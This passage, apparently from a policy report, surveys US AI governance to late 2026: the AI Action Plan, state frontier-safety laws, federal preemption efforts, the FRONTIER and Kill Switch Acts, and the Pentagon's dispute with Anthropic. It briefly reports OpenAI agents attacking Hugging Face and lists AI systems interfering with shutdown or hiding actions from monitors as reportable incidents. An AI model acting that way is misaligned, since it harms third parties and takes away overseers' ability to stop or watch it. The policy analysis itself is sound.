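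The plan placed no direct duty on developers. Its recommendations on frontier risk concern what agencies should study, test or fund, so a developer could have ignored them all without breaking the law. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery described the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) and classifies it as applying mainly to the government.

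The AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI, the government's testing center, evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers. The plan argues that because American models are ahead, their dangers are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. CAISI would also check foreign models for backdoors and compare their abilities with those of American models.

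The plan does not specify what should happen if a model does badly in an evaluation. Steptoe suggests in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that CAISI's findings could eventually lead to regulations. The plan itself suggests that regulators eventually explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Skadden expects voluntary safety benchmarks to influence what agencies look for when they buy AI, and thinks the benchmarks could become "de facto expectations" for grants and regulation.

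The AI Action Plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain their models' outputs. It recommends a research program on interpretability (why a model produces a particular answer) and control (how to keep AI systems under human direction). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, would lead the program. The plan also proposes a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

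The plan's main reason for this research is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other areas "where lives are at stake". The same research would help prevent a model from acting against its developer's wishes, but the plan's section on evaluating frontier models does not list loss of control among the dangers to test for.

**Biosecurity.** Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could use one to obtain part of a dangerous virus. The AI Action Plan recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify their customers. Biden's order had started a similar scheme that relied on suppliers to attest that they were screening. The plan calls for enforcement instead, which makes this its toughest recommendation on frontier risk, but the requirement would bind AI developers only if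 they received federal research funding. The plan also recommends that suppliers share data, so that a customer rejected by one can't simply go to another.

Under the AI Action Plan, agencies would add AI failures to their procedures for responding to cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center for sharing information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies. The plan encourages "responsible sharing" of information about vulnerabilities but does not require developers to report incidents.

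The plan supports open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because businesses can run them on private data and researchers can study them closely. It recommends helping startups and academics get computing power, and leaves the decision to publish weights "fundamentally up to the developer". This is hard to reconcile with the warning about weapons, because the plan does not recommend testing a model before its weights become public. The plan also leaves the release of closed models to their developers, but in June 2026 the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's closed models.

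Several groups that want stronger safety policy liked these parts of the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised its "forward-thinking policies" on oversight and risk. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at IAPS, a think tank that works on AI security, looked forward to the incident-response measures taking effect. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the section on evaluations in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

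### What agencies had done by 2026

At the January 2026 hearing, Kratsios testified that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". His written statement covers energy projects, exports, a program to use AI in science, and a request for public comments on burdensome regulations. It does not mention model evaluations, biosecurity or incident response. Agencies may have been working on these anyway, but the committee's briefing paper also describes most of the frontier-risk items only as recommendations. The table combines the hearing documents with what CAISI did later in the year.

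| Recommendation | Action by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test American frontier models | CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 |
| Test foreign models | CAISI assessed DeepSeek in fall 2025 and GLM-5.2 in July 2026 |
| Fund research on interpretability and control | No results in the January hearing documents |
| Require DNA screening | No new requirement in the January hearing documents; a bill on technical standards had passed committee |
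| Prepare for AI incidents | CAISI published practices for incidents during training and testing in fall 2026 |
| Support open-weight models | The National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models for science |

Agencies made the clearest progress where an existing office could start work or Congress had already provided money. The National Science Foundation announced a permanent operations center for its program that gives researchers access to computing power. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the hearing, praised CAISI's "strong report" on DeepSeek in his opening statement.

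Kratsios was less enthusiastic about this kind of testing than the plan he had helped write would suggest. He told the committee that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He wanted NIST to work on methods for measuring the specialized models that banks, hospitals and farms will use. Most businesses may well benefit more from that work, but it is less relevant to the risk of biological weapons, since a bank's customer-service model is unlikely to help anyone make one.

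The plan told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but Democrats at the hearing asked how agencies would carry out the plan after losing so many employees, according to GovExec's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had fired more than 400 people. Kratsios said he was not familiar with those firings, and pointed to a new recruitment program that had attracted interest from more than 35,000 Americans. He also said the administration had kept its proposed funding for AI research steady while trying to cut other spending.

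By July 2026, Kratsios was openly supporting more money for frontier testing. At a House hearing the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, he agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center's budget had not grown in three years. Obernolte thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million a year, but he had withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

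## The effort to replace state AI laws with a federal standard

The Action Plan gave frontier developers no direct duties, but it did not stop states from imposing their own. California, New York and Illinois have done so, and as of December 2026 their laws are the only American statutes written specifically for frontier model safety. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override, or preempt, state AI laws. If they succeed without passing a federal law on frontier safety, publishing a safety framework or reporting a dangerous incident will become voluntary again.

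### The three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect first. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used, and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, whereas the White House and Seoul commitments were not legally binding. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

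New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
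| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

California and New York can both fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading developers. The published frameworks may matter more than the fines, because an attorney general can compare them with what a company did.

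### The moratorium that the Senate struck out

In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority but which may contain only measures on spending and revenue. The Senate version therefore used BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks, to offer $500 million for AI development to states that did not regulate AI companies heavily. Democrats argued that the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back some of the program's existing $42.45 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

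The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later.

By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research center. Trump supported the attempt, but Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors strongly opposed it, and the leaders gave up in early December. In the spring of 2026, Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

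### What the December 2025 order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he promises action against the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws until Congress sets a national standard.

A president acting alone can't override state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal statutes and treaties prevail over conflicting state laws, as do regulations if Congress has given the agency issuing them the necessary power. An order directing federal officials doesn't have this force. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) explains that only Congress can preempt the state laws Trump dislikes. Some Republicans made the same point, including Florida governor Ron DeSantis, who argued that "an executive order can't block states", according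 to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

Trump could still tell officials to use the powers they already had. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Suing is potentially the strongest of these powers, because a court can strike down a state law completely. But the Justice Department has to show that the law would be invalid even without the order.

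The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on the sale of pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. SB 53 does not treat out-of-state developers worse than Californian ones. The order also suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, but no federal regulations cover frontier safety, so state laws on it have none to conflict with. A free-speech challenge looks more promising, since the state laws require companies to publish statements about their own products. The order directs officials to look for disclosure duties that violate the First Amendment.

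Trump also told officials to use federal money to discourage state AI laws. States and territories expected to have about $21 billion in BEAD funds left over after paying for broadband networks. The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also tells agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants. A state that already had such a law could get the grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. These agreements could relieve developers of state requirements without a court ruling, but only temporarily and only in states that signed. A state that refused would keep its law in force and could challenge the condition in court, because agencies need authority from Congress to add conditions to grants.

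The order's plan for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the most direct threat to the frontier laws. Trump told its chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. SB 53 mostly requires reporting and disclosure. However, the FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and would have to persuade a court that this includes the safety of AI models.

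The FTC's narrower task was to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The draft's main example was a Colorado law that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, the ruling would hardly affect the frontier laws, because they require reports about models rather than changes to their answers.

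Much of the plan depended on a list of onerous state laws that the Commerce Department was due to publish by March 11, 2026. The broadband condition applies to states with laws on that list, and the deadline for the FCC's proceeding is counted from the list's publication. The list and the proceeding were still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

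### Lawsuits and a letter to Utah

The administration's main lawsuit was over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the only state AI law named in the order. The law would have required developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", for example in hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's arguments, including free speech, interstate commerce and vagueness.

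The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Axios asked whether the suit was part of the work Trump had ordered but got no answer (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

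No court ruled on the Colorado law. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 because of doubts within the state.

In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI again, filing a statement against a Minnesota ban on services that create nude images of real people. The department argued that the ban also covered lawful and useful conduct, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said in December that the administration would not target state laws protecting children online. The order exempts child-safety laws only from the proposal to Congress, not from lawsuits or funding conditions.

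Neither case concerns frontier safety. The closest test is a suit that xAI brought without the government in December 2025 against a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A win for xAI could encourage developers to challenge the publication requirements in SB 53, although a state has a stronger reason to ask about catastrophic risks than about training data.

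The administration had more success against a bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but Republican legislators had political reasons to listen to a Republican president. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

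On October 13, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the task force into a new one that coordinates cases against foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The new task force took over the old one's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. It can still handle suits against states, but it now has many other duties.

### The March 2026 framework

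On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative proposal that the order had called for, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It is four pages long and contains "nonbinding legislative recommendations" (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, alert from the law firm Holland & Knight).

The framework calls on Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". The law firm Alston & Bird notes that these include laws regulating the development of AI, as the frontier laws do. States could keep general laws that protect children and consumers, zoning rules for data centers, and rules for their own use of AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

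Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right research group, had told Roll Call that the main objection to the 2025 moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". The framework partly addresses this objection by proposing protections for children, for people whose voices or faces others copy with AI, and for households facing higher energy bills. For AI in general, it recommends relying on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than creating a new federal rulemaking body. Since no existing agency regulates general-purpose models, a law based on the framework could have ended the states' frontier rules without replacing them.

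### Fifty rulebooks or one

Supporters of preemption argue that a company with customers in every state shouldn't have to follow up to 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers all state AI laws, so it gives little idea of what the frontier laws alone cost.

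At a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, argued that some state online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He also warned that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses may leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

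These are problems for a startup that sells software in many states, but they apply much less to frontier safety. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to file reports in three states. The three laws are also similar enough that a developer could write one framework for all of them and report every incident within New York's 72 hours. The industry's better argument is that dozens more states could pass laws with conflicting tests for the same model.

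Opponents don't want to lose the only binding rules before better ones exist. Fiefia said at the panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on, while leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He called the three years of a proposed freeze "a lifetime in AI" and joined 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, in a June letter against it.

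Opinion on preemption doesn't divide neatly by party. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Jung (2026), of the technology policy group TechFreedom, thinks overriding state laws will take a bipartisan deal in Congress, even with all three branches of the federal government involved (*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

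### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to make that deal. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. By then, Anthropic's Mythos model had led the White House to take dangerous capabilities more seriously, so a federal safety law had begun to seem possible.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that closely resemble California's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would check whether a company's framework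 was good enough and whether the company followed it. Employees who faced retaliation for reporting a violation could get their jobs back and receive twice the pay they had lost.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on matters like privacy and civil rights would continue to apply. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could preempt all three frontier laws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office also named California's training-data law and parts of its watermarking law.

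Two software industry groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, was among the critics of its preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good.

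### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills for different committees. They introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, the same week OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three tiers in the bill, each of which includes the duties of the tier below.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
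|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through an annual audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
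| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed outside organization for ongoing assessment |

The higher tiers apply only to developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on models but sold nothing would be exempt from the framework and audit duties. The bill would also let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

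Outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This test is very loose because there is no agreed way to weigh possible benefits, such as faster medical research and higher productivity across the economy, against a small chance of mass deaths.

The bill's most important new power would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model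 on these grounds, so the bill would probably stop the Commerce Department from using export controls this way, as the department did with Anthropic in June 2026.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, even though "new" could be read to spare laws already in force. The summary gives no three-year limit, so this preemption could last longer than the draft's.

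Supporters of the bill also saw gaps. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The timing matters because the government would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the rules for licensing auditors, and agencies often miss such deadlines. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, notes that the sponsors also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. Without them, employees could lose their jobs for reporting a danger through the bill's official channel.

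### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day that the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to turn their systems off. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them.

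The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to maintain the ability to cut off particular users, stop a system from producing answers, or shut it down. Companies would also have 15 days to report certain incidents, including when a system interferes with a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior.

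After such an incident, the department could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to the awkward use of export law against Anthropic. The bill does not fully fit either case. OpenAI could argue that its experimental agents were not a covered system because it had not offered them to customers, or that the attack happened during structured testing, which the bill excludes. The restrictions on Anthropic responded to what its models might do, but the bill's emergency power applies only after the department finds that an incident "has occurred". A shutdown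 order would also have limited effect on open-weight models that other people had already downloaded.

The Kill Switch Act would leave state safety laws in place. It would override only state open-records laws, so that nobody could use them to obtain the companies' confidential reports.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A broad freeze on state AI laws now has very little chance of passing.

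Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act within weeks. On November 19 she released a summary of the new version, which would use "floor preemption", meaning federal law would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

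Under a federal floor, every state would have the same minimum requirements, and Illinois could probably keep its audits, but developers would get much less of the uniformity they want. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which isn't always obvious. A state might require incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, and a court could compare that state's law with the federal law one duty at a time or as a whole.

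A stronger bill would still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. At the December 1 panel, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

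State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments. More state laws on frontier AI would strengthen the industry's complaint about a patchwork of rules, but they would give Democrats in Congress less reason to accept a weak federal standard.

In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. At the start of December, Trahan had still not released the full text of her rewrite. The main AI proposals for the year-end defense bill concerned tighter limits on AI chip exports. House leaders of both parties supported adding these limits after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

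## Government purchasing as a source of rules, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While Congress debates a safety law, federal agencies already set rules for AI developers through the contracts they sign as customers. These rules can constrain developers more than an executive order on safety. The fine for ignoring Biden's reporting rule was trivial for a frontier developer, but when Anthropic refused a contract term in February 2026, the government's response put billions of dollars of the company's revenue at risk.

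If a company won't accept a contract term, the agency can usually buy from someone else without proving in court that the company broke a rule. Agencies can also require contractors to pass a term on to subcontractors, so it may apply to a developer that has never signed a federal contract.

A purchasing rule can also push developers in the opposite direction from a safety rule. The 2023 commitments and the state laws call for more testing and precautions, but the Pentagon now wants developers to give up their own limits on how it uses their models.

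### What each administration asked of vendors

Biden's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote two memoranda for civilian agencies in 2024. The first, from March, covered AI that affects people's safety or rights, such as a program that helps decide who gets a benefit. Agencies had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and monitor it, or stop using it. In the second, from October, OMB told agencies to get the information for these checks from vendors, including details of training data and test results, and to have vendors report serious incidents. The duties depended mostly on how an agency used a model, so a frontier model that drafted press releases could involve less paperwork than a simple program that ranked benefit claims.

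Trump's Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise both memoranda, and OMB replaced them in April 2025. The new versions apply to "high-impact" AI and keep many of the same checks, including testing before use and human oversight, so less changed for vendors of these systems than the administration's attacks on Biden's policies would suggest. The new versions also add commercial terms that bar vendors from training their commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without explicit consent, and they call for contracts that make it easy for the agency to switch to a competitor.

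Both pairs of memoranda exempt national security systems, which Biden covered separately in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) directed the AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before release, if their developers cooperated. It also directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department to test their knowledge of nuclear weapons. A working group had until May 2025, four months after Biden left office, to recommend purchasing rules for military and intelligence agencies, including objective measures of safety and security. The memorandum itself therefore did not require vendors to document or change anything. A companion framework restricted the agencies instead, for example by forbidding them to remove humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

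Order 14319, which Trump signed alongside the AI Action Plan in July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models whose answers are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favor. OMB had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

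For vendors, Order 14319 is mainly a disclosure rule. A developer may build ideological judgments into a model if users ask for them or can readily find out about them. Under OMB's December 2025 guidance, vendors supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its limitations, instructions for users, and a way to report bad answers. Large developers already publish most of this. But the order also calls for contracts that make a vendor pay for removing its model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke the neutrality terms.

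Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of June 5, 2026, directs military and intelligence agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the systems they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law and government policy. These requirements apply to the agencies, but vendors will presumably have to show that their models qualify. "Controllable" could mean that a model reliably does what its operator asks, which safety researchers also want, or that its developer has no say over what the operator asks for. By June, the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over whether a developer should have such a say.

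### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history, most of which is undisputed. Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gives ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

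These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits. While they were in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. This was the most demanding purchasing rule of either administration for developers with their own limits.

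Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would do little to protect them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

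A military operation made the negotiations harder. Media reports in the court record identify it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

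On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both have military contracts, from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on.

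### Two designations and their effects

Neither post cited a statute. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let officials keep dangerous technology out of government systems. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
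| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whose contracts it can reach | The Defense Department's | Potentially any agency's |
| Court that ruled | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
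| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under both laws, Hegseth had to find in writing that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Section 4713 also normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision, but Hegseth skipped that step by declaring an urgent national security need.

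On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Trump's post had already affected civilian agencies. The Treasury Department stopped using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize it.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

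The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Two months later, the Commerce Department restricted other Anthropic models under export-control law.

### The California ruling

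Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in the appeals court on March 9, because Congress had required challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the appeals court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation on March 26. In August, she ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims.

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in a post, and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in another. More unusually, the official justification also cited the company's public statements. Michael wrote in a four-page memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked with the same limits for two years, and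 the court record did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

Lin also thought the government's conduct contradicted its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, and Michael had nearly reached a deal with the company he was calling a threat.

Michael's main technical worry, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, also turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the department runs its own tests on each replacement. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped relying on the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future model and that the department no longer trusted the company.

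Lin found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the government should have let the company respond before acting. She rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. She said the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond choosing another one.

### The appeals court ruling

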